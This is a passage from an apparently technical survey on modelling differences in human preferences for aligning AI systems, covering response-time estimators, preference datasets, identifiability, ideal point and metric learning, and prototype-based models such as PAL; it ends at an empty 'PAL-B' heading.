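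The sign estimator fails on the example with A and B because groups of 60% and 40% are not symmetric around their mean and the majority prefers A. It also fails on the example that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the problem, where 70% of users slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the time each person takes to answer. They assume the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of simple decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the item the person values more, at a speed equal to the difference in utility. The person answers when the walk reaches a boundary on either side. If we ignore the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The times also show how strong a preference is. In the example with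 A and B, the people at 5 would answer about 2.7 times as fast as the people at −1.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that the weighted choices average out to the mean difference in utility, whatever the distribution of preferences. The weight depends on the height of the boundary, which they estimate mainly from the fastest answers. The method needs only one choice from each anonymous person. They tested it on synthetic data and on an existing dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards. It matched a version that was given the boundary in advance, while an estimate from choices alone had a bias that more data did not remove.

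The main assumption is that everyone has the same boundary. A cautious person who waits for more evidence would answer slowly and so seem to care less than they do. Standard preference datasets for language models also do not record response times, and people comparing two long answers spend much of their time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time spent taking in the options, but the adjustment would have to account for much more time with pages of text than with simple laboratory choices.

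Both methods still give everyone the same ranking. Serving people differently requires data that link each person's answers. Shirali and colleagues show that a second comparison from the same user is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user labels every pair, they can build a loss that converges to the right answer, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs, and conclude that using all the data requires individual reward models.

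### Whether the dataset contains disagreement

A model can learn little about individual differences from a dataset in which people hardly disagree. Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of more than half a million comparisons between computer-generated images, is an example. In its training set, 12,487 pairs have labels from several users, and those users disagreed on only 701 of them (5.6%). If two people judge each pair independently and all pairs are equally hard, each person must pick the more popular image about 97% of the time to produce so little disagreement. That is more consistent than one would expect even from people with identical tastes, since some pairs of images must be nearly tied. However, the pairs with several labels are a small part of the dataset and may be unusually easy, so the low rate of disagreement does not show that people have the same tastes in images.

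Developers of language models often remove disagreement on purpose. They give labelers a rubric for judging responses, which might say that accuracy matters more than style. Labelers then follow the rubric even when they personally prefer the other response. Developers also choose labelers partly for their agreement. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened candidates partly on how closely their rankings matched those of its researchers. These practices make sense for reducing errors when there is one right answer, but they also remove the people and judgements from which a model could learn how preferences differ. In the first version of PAL, Chen and colleagues criticised rigid rubrics for removing this variation.

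Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset, published in 2024, to preserve differences between people's preferences. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. A survey recorded each participant's background and stated preferences, and identifiers link all of a participant's ratings. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same responses, and one cannot simply count how often they disagree. A model has to infer differences in taste from judgements of different texts, and it may confuse them with differences in topic.

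Community Alignment, which Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues released in 2025, addresses this by giving some of the same prompts to many annotators. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. Before collecting it, the team surveyed 15,000 people and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. People with different values can't show their differences when the candidate responses are all alike, so the team prompted a model to write varied responses to each question. This makes the dataset better for detecting differences between people, but its rate of disagreement is weak evidence of how often people would disagree over the responses a model normally produces.

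### Telling people apart

Even frequent disagreement may not reflect lasting differences between people. In the earlier example, 73 out of 100 annotators could have chosen the brief answer because everyone shares a mild leaning towards it, or because the annotators fall into two fixed camps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how much we can learn from the data about such cases without assuming a particular model of preference.

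Saravanan and colleagues count a choice of one response as +1 and of the other as −1, and define three quantities for each question. The first, μ, is the average answer. The second, τ, measures lasting disagreement as the variance between people's personal averages, where a personal average is the average of the answers someone would give if they faced the question many times. The third, α, is the share of answers that would be a tie, a refusal or "I can't compare these" if the interface allowed it. They assume that people who would give one of these answers choose at random when they have to pick.

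With one anonymous forced choice from each person, the data determine only μ. The share α can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, and τ can be anything up to 1 − α − μ². For the annotators judging brief answers, μ is 0.46, so τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. An even split could mean that everyone is unsure, that two camps are completely opposed, or that nobody sees a difference. A developer might want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second and ask a better question in the third.

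Asking the same people the same question twice determines τ. In both versions of the example, two different annotators disagree about the brief answer 39% of the time. An annotator who answers twice also contradicts their first answer 39% of the time if everyone leans mildly towards brevity, but never does so if the annotators belong to two fixed camps. In general, τ/2 equals the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which the same person gives different answers. Allowing people to abstain determines α directly.

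Saravanan and colleagues confirmed the pattern with simulated data that matched their assumptions. With forced choices alone, they could hardly tell which of the three actions was right. Repeating questions helped them tell when to personalise, and allowing abstention helped them tell when to ask a better question, but they needed both to identify all three cases. Real people tend to repeat answers they remember, which makes a passing whim look like a lasting preference, so the estimate of τ is too high.

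Asking the same person about different pairs is often more practical. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A B C and the other half ranks them C B A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B A C and the other half C A B. Anonymous comparisons therefore cannot distinguish these two populations, or even show whether A or B belongs in the middle of the line. A ranking of all three responses by each person would distinguish the populations, and so would two comparisons by the same person. In the first population, people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C, while in the second they prefer C to B.

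*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) makes the general case that pairwise comparisons do not identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. The simplest obstacle arises in a vector model when every person has a counterpart with exactly opposite preferences, because every pair then splits evenly whether those preferences are weak or strong.

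Under stronger assumptions, pairwise comparisons alone can be enough. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models can be recovered from them, except at exceptional parameter values. Ten items give 45 pooled probabilities, while the two sets of scores and the share of each group are only 19 unknowns. The result depends heavily on the assumption that each group follows Bradley-Terry exactly.

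The ideal point model can also break the symmetry, because the penalty |x|² is common to everyone. If half the people are at −1 and half at 1, they choose an item at 0 over an item at 1 in 61% of comparisons, compared with 52% if the halves are at −2 and 2. If the item positions and noise level are known, comparisons of enough pairs along the line would reveal the whole distribution of ideal points, blurred by the logistic noise. In practice the positions and noise also have to be estimated, so this is a fragile way to learn about a population. Even a perfect estimate of the distribution would not show where any particular person stands. Learning that requires data that show which answers came from that person.

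### Whether preference falls off with distance

People may differ in stable ways without their liking for an option falling as it gets further from an ideal. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) tested whether preferences follow this pattern among members of an Israeli survey panel. Each participant first divided a public budget of 100 between several departments, usually three, and then chose between pairs of other budgets. This gave the researchers each person's stated ideal point, so they did not have to infer it from the choices.

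They first tested whether preferences were star-shaped, which means that moving a budget straight towards a person's ideal always improves it for that person. For example, someone whose ideal is (50, 30, 20) should prefer (35, 25, 40) to (20, 20, 60), because the first budget is halfway between the second and the ideal. Of 84 participants, 40 gave the predicted answer to all ten such questions, and 63 gave it to at least nine. Someone answering at random would give all ten predicted answers about once in a thousand attempts.

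Another poll tested a form of single-peakedness, under which a participant should prefer one budget to another if it moves some departments closer to the participant's ideal amounts and none further away. Of 87 participants, 66 were fully consistent with this rule, and 79 gave the predicted answer at least 90% of the time. These results favour the general idea of an ideal point, but they come only from people who passed the attention checks, which more than a third failed.

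The exact shape of the preferences was harder to determine. Suppose again that someone's ideal is (50, 30, 20), and consider the budgets (41, 30, 29), (43, 40, 17) and (43, 26, 31). The first is best by the sum of absolute differences from the ideal, the second by Euclidean distance, and the third by the Leontief rule, which scores a budget by the smallest fraction of its ideal amount that any department gets. Amster and colleagues compared five such rules, two at a time, using pairs of budgets on which the two rules disagreed most. In 58% of cases, the participant's answers were not fully consistent with either rule. The rules may predict ordinary choices better than this, because the pairs were chosen to separate them.

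Standard distances also imply that raising a department's budget above a person's ideal is as bad as cutting it below the ideal by the same amount, and that every department counts equally. Fewer than 10% of participants came close to satisfying both conditions. A Mahalanobis distance can give departments different weights, but it still treats equal increases and cuts alike. A learned mapping, such as PAL's, could treat them differently because it can stretch one side of the ideal more than the other.

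The errors also did not fit a logistic link, which predicts that people make most of their mistakes when two budgets are almost equally good. Participants were somewhat less consistent when the budgets were nearly identical, but otherwise their mistakes did not become clearly rarer as the difference grew. Excluding the close comparisons made only a few more people fully consistent. Amster and colleagues conclude that inattention explains the errors better, which suggests adding a fixed chance of a random answer to the model.

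One experiment seems to count against ordinary distance as a measure of dislike, but it may support squared distance. Participants compared two-year budgets that either had one deviation from their ideal in each year, or had both deviations in one year and the ideal budget in the other. If dislike is an ordinary distance, the triangle inequality implies that combining the deviations is never worse than spreading them out. Most answers favoured spreading them out. Squared distance predicts this whenever the two deviations point in similar directions. For example, two separate deviations of 1 have a total penalty of 2, while a single deviation of 2 has a penalty of 4. The test covered only participants whose earlier answers suggested that they added up the two years' utilities, about 60% of those in a preliminary poll.

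### Several orderings against one

The most direct check is to test whether a model with several preference orderings predicts new choices better than a model with one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this check to the choices of seven open-weight language models. The language models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and with the two items in both orders.

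Chawla and colleagues first tested strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that every model with one fixed set of utilities and independent noise must satisfy. For nearly every combination of language model and task, the violations were too large for chance to explain, even when the wording and the order stayed fixed. This rules out a single ordering with independent noise, but not every model with a single centre. The wandering ideal point model, for example, has a single centre but violates the condition because similar items share noise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish correlated noise from several orderings.

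They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings. In this model, each answer comes either from a coin flip or from one of the orderings, chosen at random according to its weight. To test for overfitting, they split the item pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the fifth. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering, with or without coin flips. It improved predictions most for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and city populations.

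Several orderings can predict choices better than one without reflecting several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest US city in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, although Denver is 19th. The mixture captures confusion about a fact in this case. The extra orderings are easier to interpret as values in the car dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the choices that people made in such dilemmas in the Moral Machine experiment. An ordering that favours saving children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the human choices, and one that favours saving doctors and executives accounted for 26%. The remaining 15% followed an ordering that was harder to interpret.

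Researchers applying this check to human annotators should also hold out some comparisons from each person. Chawla and colleagues held out pairs of items, which tests whether the mixture predicts the pooled choices but not whether it predicts each person's choices.

Apart from the coin flips, a mixture of K Bradley-Terry orderings is an ideal point model with K points in K + 1 dimensions. Each item's K scores are its first K coordinates, and the last coordinate is chosen so that all items are the same distance from the origin. So if several orderings predict better than one, several ideal points do too. The mixture needs a separate score for every item in every ordering, which is 250 scores for five orderings of 50 items. An ideal point model needs fewer numbers only if the orderings fit into fewer dimensions, and Chawla and colleagues did not test whether they do.

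## Estimating people's ideal points and the distance they share

If one ideal point is too few and we know who gave each answer (anonymous pairs are generally not enough), the next step is to estimate each person's point. This is easiest when the items' positions are known, perhaps from a pretrained model, and people compare items by ordinary Euclidean distance. Each answer then places the person's ideal point on one side of the plane halfway between the two items.

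### Asking the right questions

Take four items at 0, 2, 5 and 9 on a line. As in Coombs's example, the midpoints (here 1, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 7) leave only 7 of the 24 rankings, one for each stretch of the line. A good question is one whose midpoint rules out about half of the stretches that remain. For a person at 6 who makes no mistakes, three such questions are enough:

| Question | Midpoint | Answer | Where the person can be |
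|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 5? | 3.5 | 5 | above 3.5 |
| 2 or 9? | 5.5 | 9 | above 5.5 |
| 5 or 9? | 7 | 5 | between 5.5 and 7 |

Everyone between 5.5 and 7 ranks the items in the order 5, 9, 2, 0, so we can work out the answers to the other three questions without asking them. Someone who knew nothing about the line could need five questions, because four items have 24 possible rankings and four answers can distinguish at most 16.

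Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, extend this to n items in d dimensions. The planes between pairs of items cut the space into regions, one for each possible ranking. The number of regions, Q(n, d), satisfies

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) Q(n − 1, d − 1),

with Q(1, d) = Q(n, 0) = 1. Four items have 7 possible rankings on a line, 18 in a plane and all 24 in three dimensions. A hundred items in a plane have about 12 million, which is a tiny share of the 10¹⁵⁸ conceivable orders. Since an answer can at best halve the possibilities, finding one of the 12 million takes at least 24 questions. If every order were possible, it would take at least 525.

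Their method comes close to this minimum. It adds the items in random order and compares each new item with those already ranked, but it needs the person's answer only if the plane between the two items cuts the region where the person's point can still be. Otherwise the earlier answers already imply the result. Once the ranking contains k items, the chance that a particular comparison with the next item requires a question is at most a constant times d/k². The next item has k such comparisons, so placing it takes about d/k questions. The sum of 1/k over all n items is roughly log n, so the average total is at most a constant times d log n. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

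The theorem assumes that the item positions are known and have no accidental alignments, that answers always agree with the distances, and that the ranking is drawn at random, with no possible ranking much more likely than the average. It applies only to the average case. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the items require at least n − 1 questions for some people.

The saving also depends on choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. Randomly chosen pairs determine the exact ranking only if they include the pair for every plane that borders the person's region, and at least d planes border it. With 100 items in ten dimensions, even a 50% chance of success requires at least 93% of the 4,950 pairs. This is a strict standard for a dataset in which annotators judged whatever pairs they were shown, since the pairs still missing are mostly near-ties for that person. Jamieson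 and Nowak also show that an approximate ranking takes far fewer comparisons. Given a correct ranking of k randomly chosen items, any possible ranking of the full set that agrees with it is wrong on only about a fraction d/k² of all pairs, up to a constant factor.

### Allowing for mistakes

The three-question search treats every answer as correct, so a single mistake permanently rules out the person's true position. Suppose the answers are noisier, with squared distances counting for only a tenth as much in the logistic formula. The person at 6 then answers the three questions correctly with probabilities 0.82, 0.67 and 0.69, so all three answers are right only 38% of the time.

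Asking someone the same question several times does not help much, because people tend to repeat their earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak instead ask about other items. If C comes between A and B in someone's ranking, then the person's choice between A and C shows which of A and B comes first, and so does their choice between C and B. A vote over the choices involving several such items can then decide the order of A and B.

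They tested this method on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds are, treating each sound in turn as the person. With positions in two dimensions, the method used 14.5% of the pairs, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of all pairs. Rankings taken directly from the positions, which had been fitted to all the data, still disagreed on 23%, so the method lost fairly little accuracy by asking about fewer pairs. But 14.5% of the pairs is about 700 questions per ranking, far more than most annotators would answer.

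Ranking items for a person requires only the region that contains their ideal point, but Massimino and Davenport study how accurately comparisons can locate the point itself. They assume that the point is within a distance R of the origin in a space of d dimensions, and they draw the items in each pair from a normal distribution around the origin with variance 2R²/d in every direction. If people make no mistakes, a number of comparisons proportional to dR/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough to locate every such point to within ε with high probability. Any set of comparisons fixed in advance needs at least about 0.74 dR/ε comparisons to achieve this accuracy for every point.

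In ten dimensions, with an allowed error of a tenth of R, the lower limit is 74 comparisons, while the upper limit is over a million because the constants in its proof are so large. The result shows that the number of comparisons needed roughly doubles when the allowed error halves, but it is little help in deciding how many to collect.

How well the answers locate a person also depends on how spread out the items are. If the items all lie close to the origin, the planes midway between pairs of them pass close to it too, and the answers show the person's direction from the origin but little about their distance from it. For example, a developer whose candidate responses are all fairly short could learn that someone wants longer ones without learning how long. If the items are too spread out, most planes miss the region where the person could be.

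Choosing questions adaptively also helps here. After a rough first estimate, one can draw new items from a distribution centred on that estimate and half as wide as before, then repeat. Each round takes about the same number of comparisons and halves the error, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes three or four extra rounds instead of ten times as many comparisons. Massimino and Davenport prove this for error-free answers. The method also requires items near the person's ideal point, which a fixed catalogue may not contain.

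When some answers are mistaken, Massimino and Davenport look for a point that contradicts only a limited share of the answers. The user sets this limit, and they suggest about twice the expected share of mistakes. The method resembles a support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two classes of data with a plane. The optimisation problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Their guarantee also covers such solutions if the fitted margin is positive.

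Under that condition, the error relative to R is at most a constant times the share of wrong answers, plus a term that shrinks roughly as the square root of d divided by the number of comparisons. This holds even if an adversary chooses which answers to reverse. Similar bounds hold when the person's point moves randomly between comparisons, as in the wandering ideal point model, and when the person answers throughout from a slightly displaced point. The constant for reversed answers is about 950, so the bound is uninformative unless fewer than about one answer in a thousand is wrong. But in simulations with 1,000 comparisons in five dimensions, the error grew rapidly only when the adversary reversed more than about 17% of the answers.

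If we assume a logistic link, we can use the more familiar method of logistic regression. The log-odds of choosing x over y are linear in the person's ideal point a, so a is the vector of coefficients in a regression of the person's answers on 2(x − y), with |y|² − |x|² as a fixed offset. Random mistakes then average out as answers accumulate. With d answers or fewer, however, the planes cannot enclose a region, and the estimate generally diverges unless we add a penalty, for instance one that shrinks it towards the group average.

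### Learning the distance as well

A pretrained model may place items well without making ordinary distance a good measure of how people compare them. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with a symmetric matrix M that has no negative eigenvalues. The squared distance from a person at a to an item at x becomes

(x − a)ᵀM(x − a).

The diagonal entries of M set how much each attribute counts, and the other entries allow attributes to interact. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) gives the example of a shoe buyer whose preferred material depends on the price. Suppose the attributes are price and quality, and M has 1 in both diagonal entries and −0.8 in the other two. If the buyer has to pay one unit more than their ideal price, they prefer a quality 0.8 units above their ideal quality. With ordinary distance, they would prefer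 the same quality at every price.

To estimate M and a together, one can again use the pseudo-ideal point v = −2Ma. The difference between the squared distances of x and y is then

xᵀMx − yᵀMy + (x − y)ᵀv,

which is linear in M and v. In one dimension, M is a single number c. Imagine that a person could report exact differences in squared distance, and that the item at 1 comes out 6 further away than the item at 4, while the item at 4 comes out 16 closer than the item at 6. The equations are −15c − 3v = 6 and −20c − 2v = −16. Their solution is c = 2 and v = −12, so the ideal point is −v/(2c) = 3.

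In d dimensions, M has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries and v has d. One person alone would therefore have to supply 65 exact differences in ten dimensions and 5,150 in a hundred. Real answers show only which item is closer, so each carries less information than an exact difference.

Xu and Davenport developed a method for the case of one person and an unknown M. For any given M, least squares gives the best ideal point, and substituting that point back leaves a condition on M alone. They search for a matrix and a set of distances that roughly satisfy this condition while contradicting the answers as little as possible. This search is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. They then compute the ideal point from M. They can also refine the result by alternating between re-estimating M with the point fixed and re-estimating the point with M fixed.

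In simulations with five dimensions and 100 items, this refinement made little difference below 40 comparisons or above 200, but in between it reduced the error by up to nearly 60%. In two dimensions, methods that assumed ordinary distance did worse when the true distance was different. When ordinary distance was correct, learning M made the estimates only slightly less accurate. Xu and Davenport do not prove how many comparisons their method needs.

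### Sharing the cost between people

If everyone shares M, the answers needed to learn it can be spread over the whole group. Canal and colleagues count d(d + 1)/2 unknowns in M and d in each person's ideal point, so a group of K people must give an average of at least d + d(d + 1)/(2K) exact answers per person.

| Dimensions | Entries in M | Answers needed from one person alone | Average with 100 people | Average with 1,000 people |
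|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 65 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 5,150 | 150.5 | 105.1 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 501,500 | 6,005 | 1,500.5 |

With d dimensions, the number of answers needed from one person alone is on the order of d². The number per person falls to the order of d once the number of people is at least proportional to d. It never falls below d, because other people's answers can't locate a given person's ideal point. The number of different items must also exceed the number of unknowns for a single person, so ten dimensions require at least 66 items and a thousand require more than half a million.

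Having enough answers does not guarantee a unique solution, because some may be redundant. Canal and colleagues prove that the minimum number is enough if the item positions come from a continuous distribution and the pairs follow a design in which each pair introduces a new item and the pairs that locate each person do not overlap with those that determine M. For a single person, they prove that randomly chosen pairs also work, with the number of items and answers growing at the same rate. They conjecture that this is also true for groups.

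For ordinary answers with mistakes, they bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the fitted model's expected loss is than that of the best M and set of points. They assume uniformly random pairs and people, items within distance 1 of the origin, fixed limits on M, the pseudo-ideal points and the differences in squared distance, and a convex loss with bounded slope. If typical entries of M and v stay the same size as d grows, the excess risk after N comparisons in total is at most of the order

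√((d² + Kd)/N),

apart from logarithmic factors. Keeping it at a given level takes a number of comparisons per person proportional to d + d²/K, which is the same pattern as with exact answers. The square root means that halving the excess risk takes four times as many comparisons.

A thousand answers per person is still unrealistic, and the representations inside language models often have more than a thousand dimensions. The count improves if people's judgements depend on only r directions of the space, so that M has rank r. Canal and colleagues then need about r answers per person instead of d. Their proof assumes normally distributed items and ideal points and a number of people at least proportional to d², although they believe that a number proportional to d would do. (Prototypes lower the count in another way, by building everyone's point from a few shared ones.)

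The method has to keep the pseudo-ideal points in the same few directions as M. In simulations with ten people, ten dimensions and a rank-one matrix, the most accurate predictions came from a joint penalty on M and the points that did this. A low-rank penalty on M alone gave less accurate predictions.

They also tested the shared distance on an existing dataset in which 48 people each gave their preference between every pair of 37 colours. Each colour had three coordinates (lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow) in a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different. Ordinary distance in that space still predicted preferences much worse than a learned M, which put most of its weight on lightness, so people can evidently see two colours as very different without caring much about the difference.

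A separate M for each person predicted better still when people answered many questions, but the shared M was slightly better below about 20 pairs per person. This case favours individual fits, because in three dimensions each person's matrix and point have only nine unknowns. Still, the result suggests that the shared distance was an approximation that helped mainly when data were scarce.

### Too few answers to locate anyone

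Many annotators will give fewer than d answers, which is too few to locate their ideal points even if M is known. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that the distance generally cannot be learned from such annotators either, however many of them there are.

The one-dimensional example shows why. If the person gives only the first report, −15c − 3v = 6, then any positive c fits, with the ideal point at 2.5 + 1/c. The person could be at 3.5 with c = 1, at 3 with c = 2, or at 2.6 with c = 10. Each additional person who gives one report adds an equation but also an unknown point, so c remains undetermined however many people there are.

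In d dimensions, the theorem covers any number of people who each give at most d answers. Even if the answers are exact, every positive definite matrix fits the data perfectly for some choice of ideal points. The theorem requires that whenever up to d pairs of items are joined by lines without closing a loop, the directions of the lines are linearly independent. Almost every finite set of points meets this condition.

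The theorem allows each person's point to be anything, and it could even depend on which questions the person got. Randomly assigning questions would rule out this dependence. In one dimension, dividing a reported difference by x − y gives c(x + y) + v. If v is unrelated to the question, regressing this quantity on x + y across many people gives a slope of c, even with one report from each person. This works if the reports are exact. Yes-or-no answers would also require assumptions about the noise and the distribution of ideal points.

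Wang and colleagues instead assume that many items lie in low-dimensional subspaces, such as groups of responses that differ in only one or two respects. They make no assumption about the ideal points. When a person compares items within one subspace, their answers are the same as if their ideal point were at a particular "phantom" position inside it, wherever the true point is. A sufficiently large crowd can therefore determine M within a subspace of r dimensions if each person gives r + 1 exact answers. Different people can compare items in different subspaces.

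We combine the pieces by solving linear equations. Suppose d is 2 and M has diagonal entries 4 and 2 and an unknown off-diagonal entry q. Items along the first axis give the 4, and items along the second give the 2. Items along the line halfway between the axes give the average of the diagonal entries plus q, which is 3 + q. If that value is 4, q is 1.

In general, if the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, the piece of M learned there is BᵀMB. Solving for the matrix that matches all the pieces gives M. When the pieces are only estimates, Wang and colleagues fit M by least squares and then replace it with the nearest matrix that has no negative eigenvalues.

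With exact answers, recovery requires that the items within each subspace vary enough to determine both the distance there and a person's phantom point, and that the subspaces together cover enough directions to fix every entry of M. If the subspaces are lines, there must be at least d(d + 1)/2 of them, which is 55 in ten dimensions and 500,500 in a thousand. The method places requirements on the items instead of on each annotator. This is worthwhile when the developer can write the items to order, but only if the space has a modest number of dimensions.

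The guarantee for yes-or-no answers is weaker and assumes that people answer according to the model with a known link function. Adding people lowers the bound on the squared error in each piece only to the order of √(r/t), where t is the number of answers per person. When each person gives few answers, the poorly located phantom points can bias the estimated distance, and this bias may not average out across people.

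The method did better in simulations than this suggests. With 80 lines in ten dimensions, two answers per person gave good estimates, and the estimates improved with more people. Items slightly off the lines did little harm, though larger deviations could. Wang and colleagues had no human data, so their work doesn't show whether real items are close enough to such subspaces.

### What no amount of data can determine

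Different fitted positions can give the same choice probabilities. If researchers estimate the positions of both items and people, they can shift, rotate or reflect the whole map without changing any distance. If they also estimate M, they can stretch the map and adjust M to compensate. They therefore either take the positions as given and learn M, or use ordinary distance and learn a mapping into the space where it applies, as PAL does.

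The scale of the noise is also undetermined, because doubling both M and the noise in everyone's judgement gives the same choices. Xu and Davenport point out that noise-free data determine M only up to a constant factor, which does not affect the ideal point or the ranking. A shared M also assumes that everyone is equally consistent, unless the model gives each person their own noise level.

Xu and Davenport prove that, for a given M, the ideal point is identifiable if and only if M is positive definite. If M gives a direction no weight, the person's choices can't show where they stand in that direction. If the weight is small, the estimate in that direction will be poor, but the error will have little effect on predictions. Xu and Davenport therefore measure the error in an ideal point with the distance defined by M, which gives such directions little weight.

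The choice of items can also prevent learning. In an example from Canal and colleagues, each item has the value 1 on one attribute and 0 on all the others, M weights all attributes equally, and everyone's ideal point has equal coordinates. Each person's ideal point is then equally far from every item, so nobody prefers one item to another, and neither the ideal points nor the scale of M can be learned from any number of comparisons.

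Two fits to the same data can look different on a plot and still make identical predictions. One should rotate and rescale the maps to match before comparing them, or compare only distances and predictions. One should also be careful when comparing the main directions of M, because when two of its eigenvalues are nearly equal, the corresponding directions can swap places or mix from one fit to the next with almost no effect on the rankings.

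### Good predictions and true positions

A model can predict choices well without having found the right positions. In the four-item example, any estimate between 5.5 and 7 gives the right answer for all six pairs. But if a new item appears at 8, the person at 6 prefers the item at 5, while an estimate of 6.8 predicts that they will choose the new one. The excess-risk bound of Canal and colleagues covers only new comparisons by the same people among the same items, so it has the same limitation. The bound holds even if the ideal point model is false, because it only compares the fitted model with the best one of its kind.

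Recovering the true M and pseudo-ideal points takes stronger assumptions. People must choose according to the model, and the fit must use maximum likelihood with the correct link function. Pairs and people must again be drawn uniformly at random, and the items must be numerous and varied enough to determine every unknown. Items whose positions come from a continuous distribution are varied enough with probability one. Under these assumptions, Canal and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate. By their bound, halving the error in M takes about sixteen times as many comparisons, compared with four times for halving the excess risk.

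The bound also worsens quickly if some choices are nearly certain, because it depends on the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible differences. For the logistic link, the slope is 0.20 at a difference of 1 and only 0.0009 at a difference of 7. The bound scales with the inverse square of the slope, so it is about 47,000 times larger at a difference of 7. Another factor depends on how well the items cover the space, and Canal and colleagues leave open how it changes with the number of dimensions. The theorem bounds the error in v, and computing the ideal point from v means dividing by M, which magnifies the error in directions where M is small.

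Good predictions may be enough for a developer who only needs to rank a fixed set of responses. True positions matter for interpreting M and for creating a new item at someone's ideal point, a use of the model that Canal and colleagues suggest.

A fitted ideal point can be misleading. Xu and Davenport fitted one to real data on 100 applicants to a PhD programme at Georgia Tech, treating the admissions committee as one person who preferred fellowship winners to other admitted applicants, and both to rejected ones. The fitted ideal applicant had a score of 162.5 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, a standard admissions test, and a grade average of 4.06 on a scale that ends at 4. This implies that the committee would mark someone down for a quantitative score above 162.5, which is implausible. Xu and Davenport attribute such results to the limited set of features, since many rejected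 applicants had higher test scores than some fellowship winners and must have fallen short in other ways.

They found the learned importance of the features more convincing. As they had expected, grades and the writing score counted most, followed by recommendation letters and then the other two test scores. But M measures importance per unit of each feature. Grades run up to 4, writing scores to 6, letters to about 20, and the other two test scores from 130 to 170. If the features entered the model in these units, as the reported ideal scores suggest, much of that ordering could reflect the scales.

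## Modelling groups with shared prototypes

Locating one person in d dimensions takes at least about d answers, and other people's answers cannot reduce that number while everyone's ideal point is free to lie anywhere. PAL reduces it by restricting where the points can lie. It learns K shared points, called prototypes, and makes each person's ideal point a weighted average of them:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K.

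The prototypes p₁ to p_K are the same for everyone. A person's weights w₁ to w_K are never negative and add up to one. With five prototypes, someone's answers have to determine only four free numbers, even if the positions come from a language model with a thousand dimensions. (K now counts prototypes, and N counts people.)

Chen and colleagues developed two versions, PAL-A and PAL-B, which treat the prompt differently.

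### PAL-A

PAL-A passes the prompt and the response together through a learned function f, which turns their pretrained representation into a position in the latent space. The person's ideal point passes through the same function. Utility is minus the squared distance between the two results, so

P(x preferred to y) = F(|f(y) − f(a)|² − |f(x) − f(a)|²).

If f multiplies every position by a matrix A, the model uses the shared Mahalanobis distance with M = AᵀA. In their experiments on text and images, Chen and colleagues instead set f to a two-layer neural network, which can also transform positions nonlinearly.

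Suppose, for example, that responses vary in detail (first coordinate) and informality (second coordinate), and that f leaves positions unchanged. The three prototypes are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). A person with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has the ideal point (0.6, 0.4). They compare a fairly detailed response x at (1, 0) with a fairly informal response y at (0, 1).

| | Position | Log-odds of x over y | Probability of choosing x |
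|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Prototype 2 | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Prototype 3 | (0, 2) | −4 | 0.02 |
| The person | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The person's log-odds are the weighted average of the prototypes' log-odds, since 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.4. This holds whenever f is linear, because the log-odds are linear in the ideal point and the weights add up to one.

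Chen and colleagues call this mixture modelling, but it differs from the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted, in which each answer comes from one ordering drawn at random. For example, someone with equal weights on the second and third prototypes and none on the first is at (1, 1) in PAL-A, and prefers a response there to one at (2, 0) with probability 0.88. Someone who switched at random between the two prototypes would prefer it with probability 0.56. PAL-A therefore suits people whose tastes lie between those of two groups better than people who switch between the two.

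When f is a neural network, the model still averages the prototypes before applying f. The network may not map the midpoint between two prototypes to the midpoint between their images, so a blend of two groups can have preferences that neither group would see as a compromise.

### PAL-B

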